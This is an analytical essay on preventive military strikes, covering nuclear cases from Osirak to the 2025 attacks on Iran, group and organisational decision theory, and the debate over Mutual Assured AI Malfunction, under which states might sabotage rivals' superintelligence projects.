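In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the media suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, but they stressed that one was still possible. In 2024 Israel and Iran attacked each other's territory directly for the first time. The condition Fuhrmann and Kreps had considered missing was therefore at least partly present by June 2025, which makes that month's attack on Iran more consistent with their theory than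 with their forecast.

### How much delay an attack buys

In a second study, the same two researchers examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids on Iraq and Syria delayed the target's programme only modestly. Attacks during wars achieved less, mainly because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where the targets were. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. In 1991, American bombers did not hit some Iraqi facilities because American officials did not know they existed.

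Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria. It had spread its facilities across the country, might be hiding others, and had enough trained scientists to rebuild without much foreign help. The missing uranium and the uninspected plant at Isfahan suggest they were right to worry about hidden sites.

Attacks have caused the most delay when the target was still far from a bomb, but these attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law because the threat is so distant. If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger, a strike may be easier to justify but delay the programme less.

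Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A state that has barely started may give up, because starting again is expensive and suppliers become wary. But an attack may speed up the programme of a state that can already make its own nuclear material, since it can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Results are mixed for states in between. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

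Some supporters of preventive action think this debate pays too much attention to physical damage. A paper from the Washington Institute, an American think tank that studies the Middle East, argues that an attack on Iran would succeed if it led the government to decide to halt work that could produce a bomb. This is a sensible standard, because a country that still wants a bomb can usually rebuild. By November 2026 Iran had announced no such decision.

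### Why some states attacked and others held back

In each case below, the two sides had already fought a war or exchanged direct attacks.

| Case | Could the target hit back hard? | Could the attacker find and destroy the key sites? | Possible partners | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1964 | Yes, in Asia | Doubtful | Soviet Union not interested | Held back |
| India and Pakistan, 1984 | Yes, including at nuclear sites | One main plant | Israel | Held back |
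| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Yes, against South Korea | Main site known | South Korea | Made a deal |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Not easily, while fighting Iran | One main reactor | None needed | Attacked |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | To some extent | One main reactor | United States declined to strike | Attacked |
| Israel and Iran, 2025 | Yes, but weakened | Several sites, some possibly hidden | United States joined in | Attacked |

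Hostility helps explain which governments consider attacking a rival's nuclear programme. Israel left Algeria's programme alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. But hostility can't explain why some hostile governments attacked and others didn't.

The target's ability to retaliate explains more. Officials openly worried about it in the North Korean case. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States carried out "an Osirak" there, the North Koreans "will be coming south". This seems to contradict the statistical finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attackers. Six selected cases can't overturn a study of the whole record, but both results may be partly right. Bitter enemies are more likely to attack each other and are often well armed, so the deterrent effect of retaliation may be hard to see in statistics.

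The chance of success mattered too. In 1981 and 2007, Israel could do most of the damage by hitting one building, and its intelligence about that building was good. The United States was much less sure what it would have to destroy in China. But India didn't attack Kahuta, even though it was a single target.

Support from allies and other powers mattered less consistently. The American government wanted Soviet cooperation against China and didn't act without it, while Israel attacked Iraq alone and accepted the condemnation that followed. Israel also bombed Syria after Bush refused to. A partner mattered more against Iran, because only the United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten the enrichment halls deep underground at Fordow.

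Iran is the clearest case of an attack on a country that could hit back hard and had spread out its facilities. By June 2025, Israel had spent much of the previous year weakening Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had damaged Iran's air defences, so retaliation looked less dangerous, though it was still a risk. Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. By June 2026, talks to end the second war were concentrating on how to reopen it, as JNS reported in *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*.

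## Why a state or a company does not decide as one person does

Expected-value theory and prospect theory describe how one person chooses. Using them to explain why India called off its attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant means assuming that India's ministers, generals and officials, as a group, had a single set of beliefs and goals. A group may not have a single set of beliefs or goals, even if each of its members does.

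### Majorities that contradict themselves

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular. If three advisers rank three responses to a rising rival, for example, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strike | Embargo | Wait |
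| B | Embargo | Wait | Strike |
| C | Wait | Strike | Embargo |

A and C prefer a strike to an embargo, A and B prefer an embargo to waiting, and B and C prefer waiting to a strike. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three would rather do something else. If they vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, the chair can get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes. To get a strike, she has them choose between an embargo and waiting first. The embargo wins that vote, and the strike then beats the embargo.

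Such cycles may not be common. If every ranking were equally likely, three advisers would produce one about 6 percent of the time.

Beliefs about facts raise a similar problem, which lawyers first noticed in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how general it is. Suppose three advisers agree that a strike is justified only if it would work and the rival is near a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to let it impose its will on everyone else.

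| Adviser | Is the rival near a decisive lead? | Would a strike work? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim wins two to one, but only C accepts both, so the majority opposes the strike. The group is inconsistent even though every adviser is consistent. The state holds back if the chair asks for a vote on the strike, but attacks if she asks for votes on the two claims and then draws the conclusion. A foreign spy who learned only that the cabinet had accepted both claims would expect an attack that most of the cabinet opposes.

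With a third condition, such as support from allies, each condition can have majority support even though nobody wants to strike. List and Pettit give the example of a company whose employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device would work, and most think they can afford it, but each employee rejects one of these claims and so opposes the purchase.

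The votes don't have to happen on the same day. List and Pettit describe a party that promises in January to lower taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut all other spending. A cabinet could drift towards war in the same way, by endorsing an alarming intelligence report one month and an optimistic military plan the next.

Changing the voting system doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce complete and consistent judgments. The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's result that no reasonable voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a coherent group ranking. But List and Pettit (2004) found in a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, that neither theorem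 simply follows from the other.

A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions. If the president alone decides, the members no longer have equal weight, and the decisions are as consistent as the president's own views. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting also gives consistent results if an odd number of advisers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. The majority then agrees with the middle adviser on every question, so its views are as consistent as his. A cabinet that divides neatly into hawks and doves is therefore easier to treat as one person than a cabinet whose members oppose a strike for different reasons.

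### Routines, departments and soldiers

Governments rarely settle such questions by vote. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, treats a government as a collection of large organisations and political actors. He explains the American blockade of 1962 in three ways. The first is the usual explanation, that a rational government weighed its options and chose the best.

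The organisational-process model starts from what each organisation already knows how to do. Leaders see the information their agencies routinely collect and choose among the plans those agencies have prepared. On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser briefly thought that France might stay out of the war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, the army had stopped updating its plan for a war in the east alone. Anyone who inferred Germany's preferences from its invasion of Belgium and France would miss that its head of state had, for a few hours, wanted to attack only Russia.

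In the bureaucratic-politics model, officials bargain, and each presses for what suits his department or career. An air force chief will probably favour bombing, and a foreign minister talks. The officials may settle on a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone.

*Rethinking Allison's Models* concludes that Allison's three models all need "substantial reformulation". Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, neither explains the crisis nor fixes the conceptual problems of the first edition. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president appoints most of the officials who are supposedly constraining him. This objection applies well to a president's senior advisers, but less well to an army's war plans, which take years to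 change.

Officials' views may not depend mainly on their jobs. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented data on 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimates of how hawkish 1,073 officials were. He and his co-authors argue that advisers' personal leanings towards force affect what the state does, even though the president makes the final decision. If so, two presidents with identical views could act differently because they had appointed different people.

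In his part of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan argues that military organisations are biased towards preventive war. Officers are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable in the long run, which can make fighting now look better than fighting later. They also tend to prefer offensive plans, which let them keep the initiative, and to leave the diplomatic consequences to politicians. Sagan's main remedy is firm civilian control, but he doubts that it will be completely effective in new nuclear states. Strong armies are unlikely to give up power, and an unpopular civilian government may not want a competent army that could overthrow it.

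The evidence for this bias is mixed. Israel's chief of staff wanted to strike first in 1973 and the civilian prime minister refused, as Sagan would expect. But in the North Korean crisis an American general, Gary Luck, warned what a strike would lead to. Richard Betts studied American Cold War decisions and reported in 1977 that military advisers were no keener than civilians to start using force, though they usually wanted to use more of it once fighting had begun. It is therefore safer to treat Sagan's claim as a reason to worry about military governments than as a rule about what generals advise.

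### Leaders who gain more than they lose

Even a leader with complete control may not want what is best for the country. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, call a leader biased if her personal balance of risk and reward from a war differs from the country's. For instance, she might keep a large share of any captured wealth while her own family does none of the fighting.

Suppose two equally strong states have $50 each. War costs each of them $20, and the winner also takes the loser's $50. Each state has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is $25 and its expected loss is $45, which is the $20 cost of fighting plus half of its $50. An unbiased leader therefore prefers peace. Now suppose one leader counts each dollar won in war as B dollars, because she gets a larger share of the gains than she bears of the losses. She prefers war if 25B is greater than 45,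 that is, if B is above 1.8.

If its leader is unbiased, the other state would pay up to $20 to avoid this war, because fighting would leave it with only $30 on average. A leader with a B of 2 would accept $5. If B is above 2.6, even $20 isn't enough, and the two states fight although the war makes both countries poorer. Fearon's result that there is always a deal both sides prefer to war therefore holds only if leaders share their country's stakes fairly closely. Jackson and Morelli prove that if neither leader is biased and treaties are enforceable, some payment will always prevent war.

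A country may want a biased leader. In the example, a leader with a B of 2.5 would demand at least $17.50 to keep the peace, and her country would collect the money without fighting. Jackson and Morelli find that when such payments are possible, at least one country chooses a biased leader. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In that version, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

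Bias can also make a leader too cautious. A dictator who expects to be shot if he loses a war has more at stake than most of his subjects do, so he may turn down a gamble that would benefit them.

### Whether groups correct their members' biases

Advisers could still be useful if they caught each other's mistakes. Whether voting helps depends on how common the mistake is. If three people each independently have a 30 percent chance of making it, a majority makes it 22 percent of the time, but if each has a 70 percent chance, a majority makes it 78 percent of the time.

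In Kahneman and Tversky's question about the Israeli pounds, 16 percent of people gambled when the choice was described as a gain and 69 percent when it was described as a loss. If random groups of three had decided by majority vote without talking, about 7 percent of groups would have gambled in the first case and 77 percent in the second, so voting would have made the effect of the description larger.

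*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* reports a similar result from the laboratory. Groups of three were less likely than individuals to choose an option that was plainly worse than another. But in tasks based on the Allais paradox, where people give extra weight to certainty, combining the members' choices moved groups further from expected-utility theory, while discussion made almost no difference.

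Experience may not help much either. In an experiment in *Groups, Group Members and Individuals*, groups of three voted repeatedly, without speaking, on which of two risky options to take. They did no better than people choosing alone and, like them, based each choice on how the previous one had turned out.

Discussion can make a group more willing to take risks or more cautious. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups chose riskier courses after discussion than their members had chosen alone. Later researchers also found shifts towards caution, and many concluded that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned.

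Kameda and Davis (1990), in *The function of the reference point in individual and group risk decision making*, compared the role of reference points in individual and group choices. In a related study in China, He and Bai (1997) had 300 people choose among bets, first alone and then in groups of three that talked until they agreed. When deciding alone, people who had just lost chose riskier bets than people who had just won. This difference disappeared in the groups, which mostly followed the majority. The result is encouraging, but members of a cabinet facing a national setback may be more likely to share a reference point than people who have just played separate bets.

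*Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Whyte, 1993) used six scenarios in which a company had already put a lot of money into a failing project. Investing more would probably make things worse but might rescue the project. Groups were, if anything, more inclined than individuals to keep investing. A government that has spent years on an arms programme faces a similar temptation.

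The tests closest to foreign policy come from Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, who ran three large group experiments. They looked at three tendencies that can make war more likely:

- taking more risks to avoid losses
- thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it
- assuming that harm was deliberate

Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Whether the members decided together or one of them was in charge made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as similar-minded ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the work challenges the idea of groups as a cure for bad decisions (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022).

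This partly justifies using psychology to explain what states do. If groups are about as biased as their members, a theory of individual bias may still predict what a small group will do. But the members of an experimental group have no departments or careers to protect, so these results don't answer Allison's objections.

### Companies and their targets

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a company as a coalition of managers, owners and workers who want different things, whereas economists often assume that a company maximises profit. Such a coalition sets targets, or aspiration levels, for profit, sales and market share, based on the company's past results and those of similar companies. The company mostly carries on as before while it meets these targets, and looks for something to change when it misses one.

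An aspiration level works much like a reference point. *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) explicitly connects the two. If companies behave like the people in prospect theory, those below target should take more risks. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas tested this in 1988 with the accounts of American companies. They used the typical return in each company's industry as the company's target, and measured risk by how much the company's returns varied over time. Returns further from the target, whether below or above it, went with more risk.

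This is weaker evidence than it looks, because bad luck can produce the same pattern. Two companies can follow the same strategy and take the same risk but get different results. If one earns 10 percent a year for five years, its average return is 10 percent and its returns don't vary. If the other earns 10 percent a year for four years and loses 40 percent in the fifth, its average return is zero and its returns vary widely, so it looks reckless even though it took no more risk than the first.

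Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton predicted nearly the opposite in 1981. They argued that an organisation under threat takes in less information, concentrates control at the top and falls back on what it already does well. A company losing ground to a competitor would keep its old product instead of risking a new one. The two predictions overlap a little, because sticking to a familiar plan can be very risky when the market has changed.

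Work by March and Zur Shapira on how managers think about risk suggests a way to reconcile them. Managers seem to switch their attention between the target they hope to reach and the point at which the company would fail. A manager focused on a target just out of reach gambles, while one focused on bankruptcy may become cautious. In 1987 March and Shapira reported that 80 percent of the executives in one set of interviews considered only the bad outcomes when they thought about risk. A model that measures risk by the spread of all outcomes, good and bad, therefore doesn't match how most of these executives thought about it.

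Targets that depend on competitors could be enough to keep a race going. If five developers each aim to have the best system, four of them are below target at any time. Under Cyert and March's theory, those four will look for something to change, and if Fiegenbaum and Thomas are right, they will accept more risk to catch up. When one of them takes the lead, the old leader falls below its target and has the same reasons to change and take risks.

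### When any one of several can act

When several actors decide independently, the outcome can be reckless even if each of them is careful and well-meaning. Suppose that each of five states could sabotage a rival's laboratory, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has a 10 percent chance of making it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 percent.

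In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that if everyone wants the common good but acts on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated what the item was worth. Likewise, the state that acts is often the one that most underestimated the harm.

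The inaction of others is therefore evidence against acting. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five actors judges it correctly 90 percent of the time. An actor who thinks the action is good should be 90 percent confident. If she then learns that the other four independently judged it bad, the chance that she is right falls to about 1 in 700. She can draw this conclusion only if the others could have acted but held back because they judged the action bad. If a company hasn't released a model because it hasn't finished building it, she learns nothing from the delay about whether release is safe.

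The 41 percent also depends on the five making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty intelligence, they will be wrong together, and the chance that someone acts stays near 10 percent.

An EA Forum (2022) entry on the curse suggests that members of a group could adopt a joint decision procedure, talk before acting, or defer to one another. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 41 percent to just under 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would make a mistaken attack almost impossible, but if each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the group would block 41 percent of the actions it ought to take.

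The case for deferring to others is also weaker in practice than in theory. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical experience doesn't clearly support their principle. Useful discoveries and justified leaks often begin with someone who ignores the majority. This supports publishing an unpopular idea more than it supports bombing a laboratory, because other people can usually reject an idea later.

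### When one decision-maker is a good enough model

Treating a state as one person can still work well. In a crisis, a handful of people usually decide, often with one clearly in charge. A model may also predict behaviour without describing how it comes about. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player, whose shots can be predicted by assuming he knows the physics, even if he doesn't. Israel's cabinet argued in both 1967 and 1973, but a single decision-maker who weighed the danger of being attacked against the loss of American support would have made the same two choices. That explanation came after the events, though, so it is weaker evidence for the model than a correct forecast would be.

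Individual decision theory works best when one leader has the authority to decide, her organisations can carry out her orders, and we know her own stakes as well as the country's. It works better for a company whose founder controls the votes than for one where the board, investors and senior staff can each block a decision. It works poorly for an arms build-up, because hundreds of budget and design choices over many years may add up to a race that nobody chose as a whole. It also works poorly when nobody is clearly in charge, as some historians say was the case in Japan in 1941.

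One check is to repeat the calculation for each person who could make or block the decision. Suppose the president would strike if she thought an attack was more than 40 percent likely, her defence minister would strike above 30 percent, and both put the chance at 60 percent. Both would strike, so treating them as one person doesn't change the forecast. If they instead put the chance at 35 percent, the minister wants to strike and the president doesn't, and a forecaster has to judge which of them will prevail.

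## Whether states would attack a rival's AI projects

The best-known proposal for stopping one state from dominating the rest through AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if one great power tried to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every power expects sabotage, none should try. The proposal assumes that governments will decide much as a careful individual would.

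They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAIM relies instead on the threat of preventive attack.

### Why a bid for dominance might invite sabotage

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. If the project succeeds and the rival keeps control of the AI, the rival might gain weapons that nobody else could resist. If the rival loses control of the AI, everyone could die. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both outcomes threaten the survival of other states, so those states would rather stop the project than wait to see which happens.

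They expect the danger to become acute when AI systems start doing AI research without people. Suppose one such system works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year. A rival that stayed six months behind would then trail by five years of research at today's pace.

They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and nobody can currently protect those above ground from the fastest missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total bill to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also choose from several levels of attack:

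- spying on the project
- covert sabotage
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- bombing or missile strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep this standoff peaceful. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke each step of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They recommend building data centres far from cities, developing cyber options so that states don't have to use missiles, and finding ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, either of which might ignore the threat of sabotage.

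The strangest condition is that states should agree not to fortify their data centres. It follows the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still deter the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite. An industry that can survive an attack is a less tempting target, but a rival may take the fortifications as a sign that the state building them is about to bid for dominance.

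### Whether a rival would see it coming

MAIM can work only if each side has a fair idea of how far the other has progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts this is possible. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which they can't see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones.

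A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough or see one that isn't there. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. False alarms are more likely when there are many developers to watch, and Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. If China had an independent 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given laboratory was close to superintelligence, it would have at least one false alarm in about 46 percent of years.

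Spying might raise tensions, because an agent who can find out how advanced a model is can often steal it too. If each side thinks the other would attack on suspicion alone, each has a reason to attack first, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal at least includes inspections and regular talks, which would help. This is a good argument for the inspections, but a weaker argument for the claim that mutual sabotage is stable by default. A state that expects to be sabotaged whether or not it is building superintelligence gains little by holding back, as Debs and Monteiro argued about secret arms programmes.

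### What would count as crossing the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger should be a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by MIRI that gives its author's views and not the institute's, objects that this trigger leaves almost no margin for error. If such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have to detect the research, decide what to do and attack successfully in that time.

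There may also be no clear moment when AI research becomes automatic. AI already helps researchers write code, and each new model does a little more of the work. A state can approach automated research in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Setting an earlier threshold for attack is also difficult, because the improvements that make a model better at ordinary programming also make it better at AI research. Developers themselves often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training.

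Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

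This answer is partly convincing. An attack on a power grid is easy to recognise as hostile even if nobody has defined the limit, whereas training a better model is normal business. A vague threat against normal business might make a developer cautious, but the developer might equally assume that it applies to someone else.

Inspections would let states draw a more precise line for when to sabotage a rival's AI project. But the MIRI essay points out that states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, and without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them.

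### What a delay is worth

Even well-timed sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, going without it is worth 0, and the project to build it costs 10. If a rival's sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, the expected value of trying is still 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to make the expected value negative. If the rival could also inflict a further loss of 20 whenever it stopped the project, the expected value with an 80 percent chance of sabotage would fall to −6, and the state would hold back.

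Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it makes failure more likely, and the second deterrence by punishment. The MIRI essay argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. It also reports that in war games where the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, both usually continued at a slower pace.

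How much a delay matters depends on how close the race is. If China is six months behind and an attack sets the American project back by a year, China takes a six-month lead, and the United States then has the same reason to attack that China had. Each further attack would probably have to be more damaging, because the victim would have repaired the weaknesses that the last one exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state. The threat could steer that state towards less dangerous methods. Protecting the project would take money and time, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They hope to postpone superintelligence for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. This claim is more modest and more believable than the original one, that no power would dare to try.

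### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney's main worry in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that the threat may not be believable. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that four are missing from MAIM: there is no clear line to cross, a rival's progress is hard to see, it may be unclear who carried out an attack, and the two sides don't yet share an understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including whether an attack would succeed.

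They also note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats can deter. Here it counts against MAIM, because it might deter China from carrying out the sabotage.

A made-up example shows how quickly doubts can weaken the case for an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders count American domination as −50 and nuclear war as −100. If domination is certain unless they act, and sabotage is sure to prevent it, they should accept up to a 50 percent risk of war. If sabotage has only a 40 percent chance of working, the limit falls to about 29 percent. If the chance of American domination without sabotage is also only 50 percent, the limit falls to about 12 percent.

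Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be compared with nuclear retaliation. A saboteur acts before the rival has finished, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the attack. Training a powerful model looks like ordinary business today, but they expect governments to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression, and sabotage as self-defence, once they grasp the danger.

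Anonymous attacks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, in which early sabotage is meant to warn the rival that worse will follow. If the rival doesn't know who attacked it, or mistakes the damage for a technical fault, it won't receive the warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. When they wrote in September 2025, the United States had bombed Iran once. It attacked again within six months, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. If the comparison holds, states may have to attack repeatedly while knowing less and less about what they are attacking.

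### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

MAIM is mostly about states that are behind. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that the leading state may be the more likely attacker. The paper sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and uses three scenarios to consider how they might apply to AGI. It finds that the chance of war is low overall, but that a state is relatively more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

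One possible reason comes from the earlier two-period model of the commitment problem. In both rows below, two units are again at stake, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points.

| Declining state | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard whose rival is about to get AGI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Peace |
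| Monopolist whose rival is catching up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | War |

The laggard has more to fear from the future than the monopolist does, but it doesn't attack because it would have only an even chance of winning. The monopolist attacks because it can expect to win, and its rival can't offer enough in the first period to make up for what the rival will demand in the second. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.1, the monopolist would keep the peace too.

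A state that is behind in AI may have better options than war. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could of their work, and then try to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. A government that planned to steal the technology would want the American project to continue, at least for a while.

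### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

The monopolist in the table goes to war because it expects to suffer little damage. James Fearon argues in another chapter of the same collection that a war between nuclear powers would be much more damaging than that. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country made far richer by AGI would still face that danger if it attacked a nuclear power.

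To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence. For a surprise attack, thousands of steps would have to go right at the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. If an enemy had 200 weapons in separate places and AGI gave the attacker an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it would rise to 82 percent, leaving nearly a one in five chance of losing at least a city.

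This calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A single method that disabled every weapon at once would change it completely, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about breakthroughs that would expose submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon replies that the defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and cut important systems off from outside networks. Disabling a command system would probably work only temporarily. If missile defences made its missiles unreliable, a state could find other ways to deliver a bomb.

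These answers are strong if the change is slow, because each gives the defender a way to respond, but weaker if AGI arrives suddenly, since moving or rebuilding a nuclear force takes years. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that efforts to restore the balance would create new dangers. He thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike.

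If Fearon is right, reaching AGI second would be unpleasant but survivable, so states would lose the main reason to attack a rival's AI project. He thinks governments should worry instead about AGI helping terrorists and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

### When belief is enough

However, leaders may not share Fearon's expectations. Mueller argues that the actual effects of AGI matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. In 1914, Germany's exaggerated forecast of Russian growth was as dangerous as a correct one would have been. In the same collection as Mueller, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike if it merely believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

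Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, takes the later version of Burdette and Demelash's study to mean that AI makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Experts who persuade leaders that AGI will be decisive may therefore make an attack more likely, whether or not they are right. MAIM has the same problem, because it deters nobody until governments believe that superintelligence would bring dominance, and that belief would also make them willing to fight over it.

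In 2026 at least one American analyst drew the conclusion that worries Mueller, arguing that if China came close to AGI first, the United States should consider strikes on the data centres involved. Such an attack is now part of the policy debate, though we can't infer from this what a president would do.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

If false beliefs are the danger, it might help to get through the period of uncertainty quickly, as Sarah Kreps argues. She expects the years before AGI arrives to be the most dangerous, when nobody can tell how advanced a rival is or what it intends. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a quick and reasonably open race would be safer than a slow and secretive one. Once AGI arrives, it might help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade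 or sanctions.

Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of training, even if the details stay secret. But she accepts that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A closer race would make states more tempted to hide their progress.

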